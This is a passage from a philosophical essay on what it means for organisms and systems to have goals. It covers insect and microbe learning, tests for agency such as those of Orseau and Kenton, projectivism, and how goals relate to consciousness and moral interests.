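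Insects can also learn from results. A fruit fly fixed to a thin wire will still try to turn in flight, and experimenters can measure which way. If a beam of heat comes on whenever the fly turns left, it soon turns mostly right, and it keeps doing so after the beam is permanently switched off. Bumblebees can learn tasks that are less like their usual behaviour. In 2017 Olli Loukola and colleagues showed them how to get sugar water by moving a ball to a target. Bees that had watched another bee use the furthest of three balls tended to use the nearest one themselves, which took less work.

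It is less clear whether insects judge expected outcomes. In 2019 Makoto Mizunami and colleagues gave crickets a version of the devaluation test. Thirsty crickets learned that a smell came before water, and then drank until they wanted no more. Crickets that had received ordinary training stopped responding to the smell, but those trained for much longer kept responding. This resembles the rats' lever pressing. But the crickets had done nothing to get the water, so they may only have been reacting to a sign, like the rats that ran to the salt lever.

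A 2006 experiment by Bertram Gerber and Thomas Hendel is more suggestive. Fruit fly larvae learned to associate a smell with sugar. In a dish with no sugar they crawled towards the smell, but in a dish with as much sugar as they had learned to expect, they ignored it. They apparently went to the smell only when it could lead them to more sugar. This is close to judging an outcome, although they were again approaching a sign. A firmer answer would require giving insects the devaluation tests given to rats that worked for their food.

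### Those who ask for less

Many biologists would say this is the wrong test for a cell. Money (2026), in *Cellular Autonomy in Evolution*, quotes Jennings's remark that if amoebae were as big as dogs, we would attribute hunger and desire to them on the same basis as we do to dogs. Dennis Bray argues that a cell's protein networks compute, and that their state, such as the tags on a bacterium's receptors, records the cell's surroundings. The philosopher Pamela Lyon thinks that cognition includes whatever an organism uses to become familiar with its surroundings, value them and act on them to survive. On this view, *E. coli* has a simple form of the cognition that people have, and its lack of neurons is irrelevant.

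Researchers designed the standard tests for animals like rats. The organisers of a 2026 workshop in Edinburgh, listed on McGivernLab's *Events*, say it is unresolved whether these tests transfer straightforwardly to microorganisms. The trouble with *Stentor* species shows how easily an unsuitable test can produce a false negative. But a better test could just as well confirm that bacteria don't learn from results, and their mechanism gives no reason to expect that they do.

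The biologist Michael Levin attributes goals even to tissues. He counts a state as a system's goal if the system spends energy to reach it and can get there despite obstacles. He places thermostats, cells and people on one scale according to the size of the goals they can pursue. His best evidence comes from development. In one experiment, tadpoles whose eyes and jaws were in the wrong places still grew into frogs with largely normal faces, because the parts moved along unusual paths until they were roughly where they belonged. In another, his group cut up flatworms and briefly blocked the electrical connections between their cells. Some pieces grew a head at each end. Weeks later, the researchers cut these worms again in plain water, and the pieces regenerated as two-headed worms, although their genes had not changed.

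The flatworm experiments show that tissue can store an end state separately from its genes, and that an experimenter can rewrite it. This fits Levin's comparison with a thermostat well, because the drug changed the stored end state much as turning a dial changes a thermostat's setting. But the worms don't meet the requirements of the learning-and-evaluation account, because how two heads had worked out for them played no part in their growing two heads again. Levin accepts that thermostats are on his scale, so he would not see this as an objection.

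#### Blood clotting

Hill and colleagues defend a wide notion of goal-directedness on different grounds. They think goal-directed activities are united by the fact that they can go right or wrong. For example, blood should clot promptly and in the right amount after an injury, and not at other times. Platelets, the cell fragments that start a clot, cannot detect an injury as such. They respond to a short sequence of amino acids in collagen, a protein that is normally hidden inside the wall of a blood vessel and is exposed to the blood when the wall tears.

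Hill and colleagues call such a thing a marker. A marker indicates a condition that calls for action, and the action follows the marker whether or not the condition is present. When a fatty deposit in an artery exposes the same sequence, platelets form a clot that can block the artery. Markers also end actions. An animal stops eating partly because its stomach has stretched. If it ate until its tissues had enough, it would eat far too much, because a meal takes hours to nourish the body.

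This improves on defining a goal by what a system regularly brings about. In an autoimmune disease, the immune system destroys the body's own cells, and two critics of Nagel argued in 1984 that he would have to call this the system's goal. Hill and colleagues can say that its goal is still to destroy infections and that it has mistaken one marker for another. They also point out that almost any physical thing could serve as a marker if it reliably accompanied what mattered. This is why learning can supply new markers, such as a light that comes before fruit juice.

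On this view, a process can be goal-directed without learning, as clotting is. But a smoke alarm also responds to a marker, and it makes a mistake when burnt toast sets it off. To exclude the alarm, Hill and colleagues must distinguish a living thing's standard from one that people gave to a device, and markers don't explain that difference. Their definition of a marker already refers to an organism's goal, so it can't explain what having a goal is either. They don't claim that it does, and they say they want to describe goal-directed activity without deciding whether the system *has* a goal. Someone could therefore accept everything they say about blood and still hold that only the animal, not its platelets, has goals.

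### Tomasello's threshold

In *The Evolution of Agency* (2022), the psychologist Michael Tomasello sets a stricter standard for agency. He calls bacteria and nematodes animate actors rather than agents, meaning that they move about, feed and avoid harm, but respond to whatever they meet without directing their behaviour towards a goal. He thinks the first goal-directed agents in the human lineage were early vertebrates, and he uses lizards as a living model of them. A lizard attends to what is relevant to its goal, decides whether to act, and can hold back. Mammals can also compare plans before they act, and great apes can reflect on their own decisions.

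Tomasello does not treat learning as enough, since nematodes learn and he excludes them. His criterion is how the animal controls its behaviour, which he models on feedback. A thermostat has a simple version of feedback control, so his account relies mostly on attention and decision. His line between nematodes and lizards also leaves it largely unclear where insects and spiders belong, since they are on a different evolutionary branch from lizards. The spider *Portia* scans its route, chooses a path and waits for the right moment to attack, so it would seem to qualify by his standards if a lizard does.

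The learning-and-evaluation account sets a similar boundary for different reasons. It excludes bacteria because their responses don't change with their results, and an experiment could settle whether it includes nematodes. Evidence of this kind seems a better basis for excluding an animal than how simple its behaviour looks, since simple-looking animals have often turned out to do more.

In the table, a creature meets the ownership condition if it has a good of its own, and many philosophers think every living thing has one.

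| Organism or system | Learning | Evaluation | Ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood clotting | No | No | No, the good is the animal's |
| *E. coli* | No, only a short memory | No, though Lyon would call its responses valuing | Yes, but disputed |
| *Paramecium* and *Stentor* | Disputed: they habituate, conditioning is contested, and escape learning failed a key control | Not shown | Yes, but disputed |
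| Slime mould | Not shown, though it habituates | Not shown | Yes, but disputed |
| Pea plant | Not shown, and even association is disputed | Not shown | Yes, but disputed |
| Nematode | Probably, if it learns the turn and not just the place | Disputed: illness changes what attracts it | Yes |
| Digger wasp | Probably, but the evidence is old | Disputed: it adjusts to the larva's needs | Yes |
| Fruit fly | Yes | Disputed: larvae act as if they expect a gain | Yes |
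| *Portia* | Yes | Disputed: its detours suggest it | Yes |

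## Where calling something a goal becomes meaningful

If blood clotting, flatworm tissue and thermostats all have goals, it is hard to say why a marble settling in a bowl does not. Nagel thought it mattered to exclude such cases, and Bedau quotes his argument that if every process that returns to a steady state were goal-directed, the term would apply to "well nigh all processes" and so be superfluous. Saying that a thing had a goal would then tell someone who already knew it obeyed the laws of physics almost nothing more.

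This argument is weaker against people who treat having a goal as a matter of degree. Everything on Earth has a temperature, and temperature is still a useful concept because some things are hotter than others. Levin, who puts thermostats and people on one scale, could say the same about goals. But his scale would have to measure something that a causal description leaves out. Saying that the marble's goal is the bottom of the bowl lets us predict where it will stop, but we could already predict that from the shape of the bowl.

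People who argue about whether goal talk is meaningful may be asking any of four questions:

1. When is it true that a thing has a goal?
2. When does a goal help us predict what the thing will do better than a description of causes does?
3. What evidence could support the claim that it has one?
4. Is there a sharp line between things with goals and things without?

Whether something has a goal is a separate question from whether assuming it has one helps predict its behaviour. A completely paralysed man may want a drink of water, even though this predicts nothing he will do and none of his movements are evidence of it. Assuming that a chess program wants to protect its queen helps a person play against it, whether or not the program wants anything. Having a goal can also differ from lacking one without a sharp boundary between them, just as day differs from night even though nobody can name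 the second at which night begins.

### Goals as inner states

For a realist about goals, whether a thing has a goal is a fact about the thing. Okasha proposes a realist account, in which having a goal means having an inner state that represents the end state and helps bring it about. The representation need not be a conscious plan, since cognitive scientists also attribute representations to parts of the brain without the person being aware of them. The proposal also allows for goals directed at things that aren't there, because a cat can represent a mouse when there is no mouse.

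According to Okasha, if the processes that people call goal-directed share such a mechanism, they form a natural kind, which is a class (like gold) that exists whether or not anyone groups its members together. If they share no such mechanism, or if the mechanism picks out the wrong processes, he thinks we should conclude that they don't form a natural kind.

The rats' reduced pressing for poisoned food is good evidence of such a state, since they must have had some record of which food they got by pressing. But the proposal probably covers thermostats too, so a realist who wants to exclude them needs a further requirement, which the learning and evaluation conditions could supply.

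Nagel complained that nobody can see the inner program, which bears on the third question, about evidence. *Review of Ernest Nagel, Teleology Revisited and Other Essays* agrees with him that people attribute goals without being able to examine such a program. Neuroscientists can now examine some of what he thought was out of reach. In 2024 Mohamady El-Gaby and colleagues reported that cells in the frontal cortex of mice track the animal's progress towards its next goal. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, take this to mean that a mouse can reach a goal without explicitly representing it. But a cell that fires when the mouse is halfway to its reward must depend on something about where the reward is. The finding may show only that brains store goals in an unexpected form.

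### Goals as useful descriptions

In Dennett's terms, we take the intentional stance towards something when we predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. We take the physical stance when we predict its behaviour from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. Dennett thinks that when the intentional stance predicts behaviour well, it is a mistake to ask whether the behaviour also stems from real desires.

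Dennett argued that not everything counts as having a goal, because a goal is worth attributing only if it helps us make predictions that we couldn't make as easily without it. In a 1981 essay, he imagined someone who says that a lectern wants to stay at the centre of the civilised world and believes it is already there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but anyone could predict that without attributing a desire to it.

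In the same essay he imagined Martians who could predict everything people do by calculating how their particles move. They could foresee a stockbroker placing an order, down to the movements of his fingers as he dialled. But they would miss that he could have moved his fingers in countless other ways and still placed the same order. The best argument for the stance is that it picks out a pattern that holds across many different physical causes and exists whether or not anyone notices it.

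Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the choice between stances into a calculation. A device model specifies how a system responds to each input, while an agent model specifies what the system is trying to achieve and derives its actions from that. Let *D* be the probability that the device models together give to the observed behaviour, and *A* the probability that the agent models give it. If the two kinds of model start out equally likely, then

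P(agent, given the behaviour) = A / (A + D)

In the most general version, simpler descriptions count for more, and each extra bit of length halves a description's weight. If we say that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, we still have to explain why it follows a parabola, so Newton's laws do better. A thermostat is a borderline case because "if the room is colder than the setting, start heating" is about as simple as "keep the room close to the setting". AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, includes a network that can play well without looking ahead. Describing this network as a device would take a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, so "it wants to win" is a much shorter description.

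Orseau and colleagues tried this out on a triangle that moved around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Modelled as a device, the triangle could respond only to its last move and to what was in front of it. With 24 such situations and four possible moves, it could follow any of about 280 trillion fixed rules. Modelled as an agent, it had one of only four goals, each to reach a particular balloon. Both kinds of model allowed for some mistakes.

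When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the evidence favored the device models by more than 100 million to one. When it went straight to a balloon, the evidence favored the agent models by about 940 to one. That ratio rose to nearly 100,000 to one when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because that balloon was hard to reach and a simple set of reactions would have been unlikely to get there.

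Other results depended more on which models the researchers had included. In one run the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. The device models fitted this better than agent models that couldn't change goals, but much worse than agent models that could. Running in circles would have been a good way to patrol the room, but patrolling wasn't among the four goals. When the triangle moved at random, the calculation made it 92 per cent likely to be a device, although neither kind of model predicted its movement well, because device and agent were the only options.

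Orseau and colleagues accept that the answer depends on the observer's knowledge and computing power. They also point out that, if computing time doesn't matter, a device description can include a program that works out the best action for any goal. The device description can then predict anything an agent description can, and is longer only by a fixed amount. This seems to support Dennett's Martians, who never need to mention goals, but a device description that contains a goal and a procedure for pursuing it still mentions a goal. If that is the shortest full description of how a system works, there is some reason to think the system has the kind of inner state Okasha proposes.

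### Goals as projections

Projectivism about goals is the view that observers read goals into nature rather than find them there. One version holds that goal talk has no place in science, while another keeps it as a useful fiction. Okasha gives three reasons for taking projectivism seriously.

Unlike "function", "goal-directed" is not a technical term in biology and isn't widely used there, though it is common in neuroscience and psychology. Its rarity in biology makes it odd that Mayr and Nagel took goals for granted, but it doesn't prove that goals are unimportant.

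Okasha also finds the class suspiciously mixed, since it includes engines, embryos, foraging animals and people writing articles. Someone who finds out how a tadpole becomes a frog has learned nothing about how a salmon finds its stream.

People seem to be biased from a young age towards seeing purposes. In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed students a short film of two triangles and a circle moving around a rectangle. Nearly all described it as a story about living beings, often with a fight and a chase. So we may group the supposedly goal-directed processes together because they all remind us of someone trying to do something.

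These are good reasons to doubt the mid-century concept, which had to cover embryos and engines. They count for less against the learning-and-evaluation account, because animals that learn from results and judge expected outcomes are a less mixed group, and experimenters can test for both abilities. A bias towards seeing goals explains why people sometimes see them where there are none, but it is no reason to doubt that some things have goals.

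Projectivism is more persuasive about particular cases. Okasha thinks that explaining the detours of the spider *Portia* by beliefs and desires would be projection, because the spider follows a simple visual rule at each moment. Such an explanation would also make the rule harder to discover.

### Where the observer draws the boundary

Samengo (2017), in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, argues that whether a system has a goal depends on what the observer counts as part of it. She starts from plasticity, where many starting states lead to one end state. This lowers the system's entropy, which is roughly a measure of how many states it could be in. She holds that an observer can attribute a goal whenever this happens.

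Her main example is a thought experiment by the physicist James Clerk Maxwell. Two chambers of gas share a wall with a small door, and a demon opens the door only for molecules moving from right to left. Eventually all the gas is on the left. With 100 molecules, there are 2¹⁰⁰ ways they could have been distributed between the chambers at the start, but only one at the end. An observer watching only the gas might say that it wants to shrink.

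But the laws of physics are reversible, so the information about where each molecule started can't have disappeared. It is now in the demon's memory. If the observer counts the demon as part of the system, the total entropy has stayed the same, and on Samengo's definition there is no goal. She concludes that observers create agents by choosing boundaries, and that they do so when it gives them a simple way to predict things. If the demon worked only intermittently, describing the gas as wanting to shrink would predict its behavior badly, and an observer would need a better model.

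Her definition has the fault Nagel warned about. A marble loses all trace of where it started as its energy turns into heat, so if we ignore the heat, the marble also has a goal by her definition. She admits that, on her view, whether something has a goal depends much more on the observer than on the world.

She is right that the answer can depend on where the boundary is drawn, but it doesn't follow that observers create goals. The population of London depends on where London ends, but once someone has drawn the boundary, the observer doesn't decide how many people live inside it.

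Some boundaries are also better than others, and an experiment can show which. Suppose a child is steering a radio-controlled car towards a dog, and someone secretly rewires the car so that it turns the wrong way. After a few mistakes, the car heads for the dog again. An observer who didn't know about the child might think the car had adapted. If the observer jams the radio, the car will stop correcting its course, which shows that the adaptation depended on something outside the car.

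### Degrees and dimensions

The fourth question was whether there is a sharp line. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) describes a ranking of agents by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. The simplest agents apply fixed rules to what they currently perceive, and the next ones add a simple internal model. Agents that learn form a separate category. The paper uses a stricter notion of agency, and treats thermostats and cells as "agent-like" only in a broad, metaphorical sense.

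Ranking things on a single scale of goal-directedness can force comparisons that have no answer. A toddler may invent three ways of reaching a biscuit and lose interest within a minute, while a wasp may stock the same burrow with food for days but invent little. It would be better to say the toddler is more flexible and the wasp more persistent than to ask which has more of a goal. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) cites a list by Richard Ngo that separates six dimensions of goal-directedness: self-awareness, planning, choosing by consequences, scale, coherence and flexibility.

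Okasha thinks Dennett may well be right that no sharp line separates real desires from apparent ones, because most biological attributes come in degrees. He adds that there can be clear cases on either side even if some cases are borderline.

The learning-and-evaluation account can accept that having a goal is a matter of degree and still answer Nagel. Creatures vary greatly in how much their behaviour depends on earlier results and on how good they expect an outcome to be, but for a stone or a marble the amount is zero. Wealth also comes in degrees, and having a little money is still different from having none. It may be hard to tell whether a particular worm is slightly above zero, but that is a problem of evidence.

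### Changing what an action brings about

Orseau and colleagues look only at what a system does, whereas Kenton and colleagues define agents as systems that would change their policy, meaning their rule for choosing actions, if their actions influenced the world differently. A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe is not an agent by this definition, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

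They give the example of a mouse on the middle one of three squares. It can go left or right, but there is ice, and with a probability of 0.25 it slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

If it tries to go left, its chance is 0.3. The experimenter can now change either the cheese or the ice.

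| Chance of slipping | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Chance of cheese if it tries right | Chance of cheese if it tries left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The last row is the most informative. The cheese is usually on the right, but the ice is now so slippery that the mouse does better by setting off to the left. A mouse that had learned what its movements led to would go left, while one that was simply attracted to cheese would go right.

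The method can also distinguish what the mouse wants for its own sake from what it wants as a means. Suppose the experimenter makes the cheese equally likely to appear wherever the mouse ends up, and then changes the ice. If the mouse wants only the cheese, it has no reason to adjust. If it still adjusts to reach the right-hand square, it apparently wants to be there.

Kenton and colleagues raise two objections to Orseau's approach. If a system makes only one choice between left and right, its behaviour is so simple that mentioning a goal can't shorten the description. And because the approach considers only actual behaviour, it might count the rock in the pipe as an agent.

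The test has limits too. The mouse needs a chance to discover the change, for example through repeated trials. The proof that the method identifies agents correctly also assumes that agents always choose the best action and that experimenters can change every relevant part of the situation. Real animals often don't choose the best action, so one that fails the test may still have a goal, like the chicks that chased their retreating bowl.

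The thermostat brings back the problem of boundaries. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, so it is not an agent. But if its designers had known about the cooler, they would have built it differently. Kenton and colleagues accept that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. They treat most programs trained by reinforcement the same way, because a program that has stopped learning usually won't adapt, but the training process would have produced a different program. By the same reasoning, a plant together with its evolutionary history would seem to be an agent.

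The learning condition avoids this because it depends only on what happened in the creature's own life. Under this condition, a rat that has lost the ability to learn can still have a goal, whereas under Kenton's test the rat by itself is no longer an agent if it can't adapt. Kenton's test is therefore better for finding goals than for defining them.

A 2024 proof by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt connects this test with inner states. It shows that a system that does nearly as well as possible under a wide enough range of changes must have learned an approximate causal model of its surroundings, assuming the system is told about each change. This suggests that realists and people who look only at behaviour may disagree less about very adaptable creatures than about simple ones, though it doesn't show that an animal that passes two or three tests has such a model.

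#### Two levers

Suppose an animal has two levers, and only the left one brings food. The experimenter switches the food to the right lever and gives the animal time to find out. On a goal model, in which the animal wants food and learns how to get it, the probability that it will move to the right lever is 0.9. On a fixed-rule model, the probability is 0.1. The animal moves. The experimenter then makes a different change, so that food comes only if the animal waits before pressing, and the animal starts waiting. If the two models give this shift the same probabilities as before, and the shifts are independent, even odds become

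1 × (0.9 / 0.1) × (0.9 / 0.1) = 81 to 1

which is a probability of 81/82, or about 99 per cent, for the goal model.

This result depends on the independence of the two changes and on the starting odds. If the second change had put the food back on the left, an animal that switched levers every hour might have followed both changes by luck. If the starting odds had been 999 to 1 against a goal, as they might reasonably be for a thermostat, the same two shifts would raise the probability only to about 7.5 per cent.

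The calculation also compares only two models. An animal that relied only on stored values could learn to follow both changes as well. If this third model also gives each shift a probability of 0.9, and all three models start out equally likely, the results are very different:

| Model | Before | After two shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Judges expected outcomes | 33.3% | 49.7% |
| Stores values for actions | 33.3% | 49.7% |
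| Follows a fixed rule | 33.3% | 0.6% |

The shifts nearly rule out a fixed rule, but no number of them can distinguish between the remaining two models, whereas outcome devaluation can. If the animal pressed less once the food repelled it, and this result had a probability of 0.9 under the first model and 0.1 under each of the others, the probability of the first model would rise to about 90 per cent.

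Whoever builds the models supplies the numbers 0.9 and 0.1. An engineer could build a thermostat that reverses its wiring whenever the room gets colder with the heater on. It would pass the cooler test by following a fixed rule, and an observer who gave that reversal a probability of 0.1 would be wrong. The best changes to test with are therefore ones that neither a designer nor evolution could have prepared the system for.

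### Whether any measurement is objective

In 2024 Matt MacDermott and colleagues proposed measuring a system's goal-directedness by how well we can predict its behaviour if we assume it is trying to maximise something. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that no such measure is objective. They think such a measure only indicates how well a particular formal model fits a system.

In some of the examples, behaviour gives no evidence of a goal. If there is no cheese on the grid, every route is equally good for getting cheese, so a mouse that wants cheese may behave just like one that is wandering about. If the mouse falls into a black hole whichever way it goes, nobody can tell whether it wanted to. But an experimenter can put the cheese back or provide a way to avoid the black hole. One situation may not be enough to reveal a goal, and the test by changed consequences already allows for that.

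Their objection about detail is harder to answer. A mouse might want cheese, this piece of cheese, something yellow, or cheese that it can eat now. An experimenter can separate any two of these by offering one without the other, but there will always be finer distinctions to test, so experiments may never identify a goal exactly. They can still rule out many possible goals, just as we can know that someone is in Paris without knowing which street she is on.

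Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that researchers can find goals by looking inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then trained other programs to identify a network's task from its weights. These programs did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks do not directly encode their goals and that many different internal arrangements can serve the same goal. This is a reasonable warning against expecting every system to store a goal in the same place. But the networks only sorted points into classes, much as AlexNet sorts images, so it isn't clear that they had goals.

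Rajcic and Søgaard also consider two mice competing for one piece of cheese, where each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do. With more mice and more moves, the calculations soon become impractical. They admit that failing to measure something is not evidence that it is absent, and they accept that existing measures may be useful in practice. They recommend watching how behaviour develops in simulations of many interacting agents. Their arguments give good reasons for caution about the third question, but they don't settle the first, because a mouse may want cheese even if no formula can express exactly how much.

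### Whose goal the test finds

A taxi driver changes his route when a road closes, so the test by changed consequences would show that he is trying to reach the airport. But only the passenger cares about being there. If the passenger stopped paying, the driver would probably stop driving, which would show that the airport mattered to him only as a means to the fare. Further tests of the same kind could show what he wanted the money for.

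For a program that learns from points, the same procedure would trace its behaviour back to the points. If the program changed its behaviour whenever the way to score changed, and stopped adjusting once nothing it did affected the score, this would be good evidence that it was pursuing points for their own sake. But these tests could not show whether the program had a good of its own.

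## Goals, feeling and interests

Changing what an action brings about can't show whether a creature feels anything. The rats in the poisoned-food experiment presumably found the food disgusting, but Adams and Dickinson counted only their lever presses. On the learning-and-evaluation account, those rats would have had a goal even if they had felt nothing.

Some people think a creature that felt nothing couldn't have goals, because nothing could be good or bad for it. Others accept that it could have goals but see no reason to care about them. Whether evaluating requires feeling is a question about minds, and answering it doesn't settle the ethical question of whether a creature's goals give anyone a reason to treat it well.

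### Evaluation without feeling

People can learn to fear pictures they don't know they have seen. In a 2014 experiment cited in *In Search of the Origins of Consciousness*, Ottmar Lipp and colleagues showed volunteers pictures of snakes and wallabies without the volunteers being aware of them, and gave shocks after some of the pictures. The volunteers' bodies came to react more to the pictures paired with shocks, whether these showed snakes or wallabies.

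But the volunteers felt the shocks, and only the warning went unnoticed. Better evidence would be an outcome that people work for without noticing anything good about it. In 1991 R. J. Lamb and colleagues had former heroin users press a lever thousands of times for an injection. The users gave up when the injection was a placebo. Most kept working for a low dose of morphine, even though they rated it no better than the placebo. In 2005 Piotr Winkielman, Kent Berridge and Julia Wilbarger flashed happy or angry faces at people too briefly for them to notice. Thirsty people drank more after the happy faces than after the angry ones, although their reported moods did not differ.

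Rating scales can miss a faint feeling, so these experiments don't prove that the volunteers felt nothing. They also don't show anyone judging an expected outcome without feeling. The former heroin users thought the low dose was worthless, so they would have stopped pressing if they had acted on that judgement. Something more like a stored value seems to have kept them pressing, and stored values alone don't meet the evaluation condition.

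Feeling is more likely to play a part in judging expected outcomes. Dickinson and Balleine have proposed that pleasure and disgust exist to make incentive learning possible, since a rat that tastes a food again can feel what it is now worth. In 1995 Balleine and colleagues tested this with an anti-nausea drug. They gave rats an aversion to the rewards they had been working for, then let them taste the rewards again, sometimes under the drug. The rats later worked harder for rewards they had tasted under the drug, as if they had not fully discovered that these were disgusting.

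However, the drug prevents nausea by blocking a chemical signal, and that signal might lower the food's stored value whether or not the rat feels it. A computer program can also store a value for each outcome, correct that value when the outcome occurs, and choose its actions accordingly. We can explain how it does this without supposing that it feels anything. So even if rats evaluate outcomes by feeling, evaluation itself may not require feeling. If having a goal required feeling, finding out whether a cricket has a goal would also be as hard as finding out whether it is conscious.

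### Learning as a sign of consciousness

Even if evaluation doesn't require feeling, animals that learn well enough may in fact feel. The neurobiologist Simona Ginsburg and the evolutionary biologist Eva Jablonka think that one rich kind of learning, which they call unlimited associative learning, shows that an animal is conscious, meaning there is something it is like to be that animal. *Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness* (Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka, 2020) defines this kind of learning by five abilities.

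| Ability | What a bird with this ability might do |
|---|---|
| Learning about combinations | Avoid insects that are black and yellow, buzz, and have a certain smell |
| Learning about new things | Learn that a pattern it has never met before means food |
| Building chains | Learn that a sound means the pattern, which means food |
| Bridging gaps in time | Connect a sound with food that arrives after the sound has stopped |
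| Revising values quickly | Lose interest in the pattern once the food has made it ill |

The learning is "unlimited" in the sense that no animal could live long enough to form all the associations open to it.

Birch and colleagues borrow their strategy from research on the origin of life. Biologists disagree about what life is, but they largely agree on a list of capacities, such as metabolism and reproduction, that together are enough for it. Some have argued that open-ended heredity could not have arisen without all of these capacities. If so, it can serve as a sign of life even though nobody has defined life. For consciousness, Birch and colleagues list eight capacities, including selective attention, sharing information across different systems in the brain, and distinguishing oneself from the rest of the world. They then argue as follows:

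1. In a living organism, the eight capacities together are enough for consciousness.
2. Unlimited associative learning could not have evolved in an organism without all eight.
3. So an organism that has evolved unlimited associative learning is conscious.

On present evidence, they would include most vertebrates, octopuses and their close relatives, and some arthropods, such as honeybees and fruit flies. They think nematodes and sea slugs probably lack this kind of learning, though this would not show that those animals feel nothing. They admit that researchers have mostly tested the abilities separately, so even for rats it is a conjecture that they have all of them. A computer program that learned in this way would not refute their view, because its abilities would derive from the conscious people who built it.

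Quick revision of values is close to the evaluation condition, and Birch and colleagues mention outcome devaluation as an example of such revision. But an animal might learn to press one lever for one food, stop when the food became repellent, and be unable to do anything else on the list. This animal would have a goal, but their argument would not show that it was conscious.

Higher-order theorists dispute the claim that the eight capacities are enough. They hold that a creature is conscious only if it represents its own mental states, which an octopus might not do. Birch and colleagues reply that nobody has given convincing evidence for this extra requirement.

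The claim that the learning needs all eight capacities seems weaker. Birch and colleagues argue only that it needs "some basic form" of attention, information-sharing and so on. Most people would probably agree that an animal with sophisticated versions of all eight was conscious, but they might not agree if the versions were very basic, and very basic versions may be all that the learning requires.

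*Designing Brains for Pain* contains a more general objection, that Ginsburg and Jablonka simply assume that complex learning depends on feeling. One of their examples is an octopus that learned from shocks not to attack a red ball but still approached white balls of the same shape. Other researchers found that a simple circuit with signals running in only one direction could explain this. The octopus is also not a very good example of learning about combinations, because it could have told the balls apart by brightness alone. A better test would punish attacks on red balls but not on white balls or red cubes.

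Birch and colleagues propose testing the connection in people, who can report what they experience. If they are right, people should be unable to learn in these richer ways about pictures that an experimenter has hidden from awareness, though they might still learn in simpler ways. The same should hold for people with blindsight, who can respond to things in part of their visual field without consciously seeing them.

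A 1998 study by Robert Clark and Larry Squire provides some encouraging evidence about learning across gaps in time. They played people a tone before a puff of air to the eye. When the tone lasted until the puff, people learned to blink at the tone whether or not they had noticed the connection. When there was a gap between the tone and the puff, only those who had noticed the connection learned. But everyone had heard the tone, so learning across the gap was associated with knowing about the connection rather than with experiencing the tone.

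In 2009 Tristan Bekinschtein and colleagues reported that some patients diagnosed as being in a vegetative state could also learn across a gap, while volunteers under anaesthetic could not. Either these patients were conscious without anyone realising it, or this kind of learning doesn't require consciousness. We can't determine which from the experiment alone, and the same difficulty would arise with a bee that had all five abilities. Even if experiments confirmed the connection between learning and consciousness in people, a bee's brain might be able to learn in the same way without consciousness. Rich learning is therefore some reason to think an animal feels, but not proof.

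### What a stone lacks

Feinberg (1974), in *The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations*, uses the Taj Mahal to explain why mere things have no interests. The building has no wishes, urges, aims or drives, so nothing can help or frustrate it, and a caretaker can't look after it for its own sake. But a trustee who manages a dog's inheritance can act on the dog's behalf, because the dog has appetites and simple purposes.

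Trees are harder to exclude, since they develop according to their own nature. Feinberg argues that interests consist of desires and aims, which require something like belief. A creature that wants X in order to get Y must at least expect X to bring Y. He would not attribute a desire to something that came into existence "wound up" to pursue Y without any such beliefs. He grants that a tree needs water, but a car needs oil too, and running out is no tragedy for the car. Gardeners even call a bush flourishing after they have pinched off its dead flowers to stop it from making seeds.

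The rats in the poisoned-food experiment had the sort of expectation Feinberg asks for, since they connected pressing with one particular food. *E. coli* looks more like something wound up. So he draws the line in roughly the same place as the learning-and-evaluation account, though he doesn't require learning. Combining his view of interests with that account gives an argument:

1. Only beings with desires or aims have interests.
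2. Only creatures that learn from results and judge expected outcomes have desires or aims.
3. All such creatures have interests.
4. Other people should give those interests some weight.

On this account, having a goal requires learning and evaluation. That doesn't imply that having interests requires having goals, and the account's defenders have good reason to reject that further claim. A newborn rabbit that has learned nothing yet may have no goals on their view, but if it is in pain, it surely has an interest in the pain stopping. Goals and interests can also conflict, as with the rats that starved while pressing a lever for brain stimulation. So a creature's goals might show that it has interests without showing what those interests are.

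Feinberg thinks that having interests makes it possible for a being to have rights, but that whether it has any is a further moral question. He adds that people have no choice but to treat many lower animals as pests.

### Feeling, life and matter

The philosopher Peter Singer holds that a being has interests only if it can suffer or enjoy things. In *Animal Liberation* (1975), he wrote that a stone has no interests that a schoolboy could harm by kicking it along the road, whereas a mouse has an interest in not being kicked. In *Boundaries of Consideration*, Godfrey-Smith (2023) uses "sentientism" for the view that all and only sentient beings deserve moral concern. On Singer's view, a creature that learned and evaluated without feeling anything would have goals but no interests.

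Feinberg thinks a person can be injured without ever feeling it. In his example, a malicious liar ruins someone's reputation in a remote part of the country, but the victim never finds out and suffers no other consequences. Feinberg thinks this still injures the victim, because he wanted to have a good reputation and not merely to avoid hurt feelings. Singer's defenders can reply that the victim's desires count only because he is conscious. If so, consciousness matters, but not only because it makes pain and pleasure possible.

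David Chalmers made a similar point in *Reality+* (2022). He imagined beings who are conscious and have aims but feel no pleasure, pain or other emotion, and thought it would be monstrous to kill one to save an hour on the way to work. His judgment is convincing, but these beings are conscious, so the example doesn't show that goals would matter without any experience.

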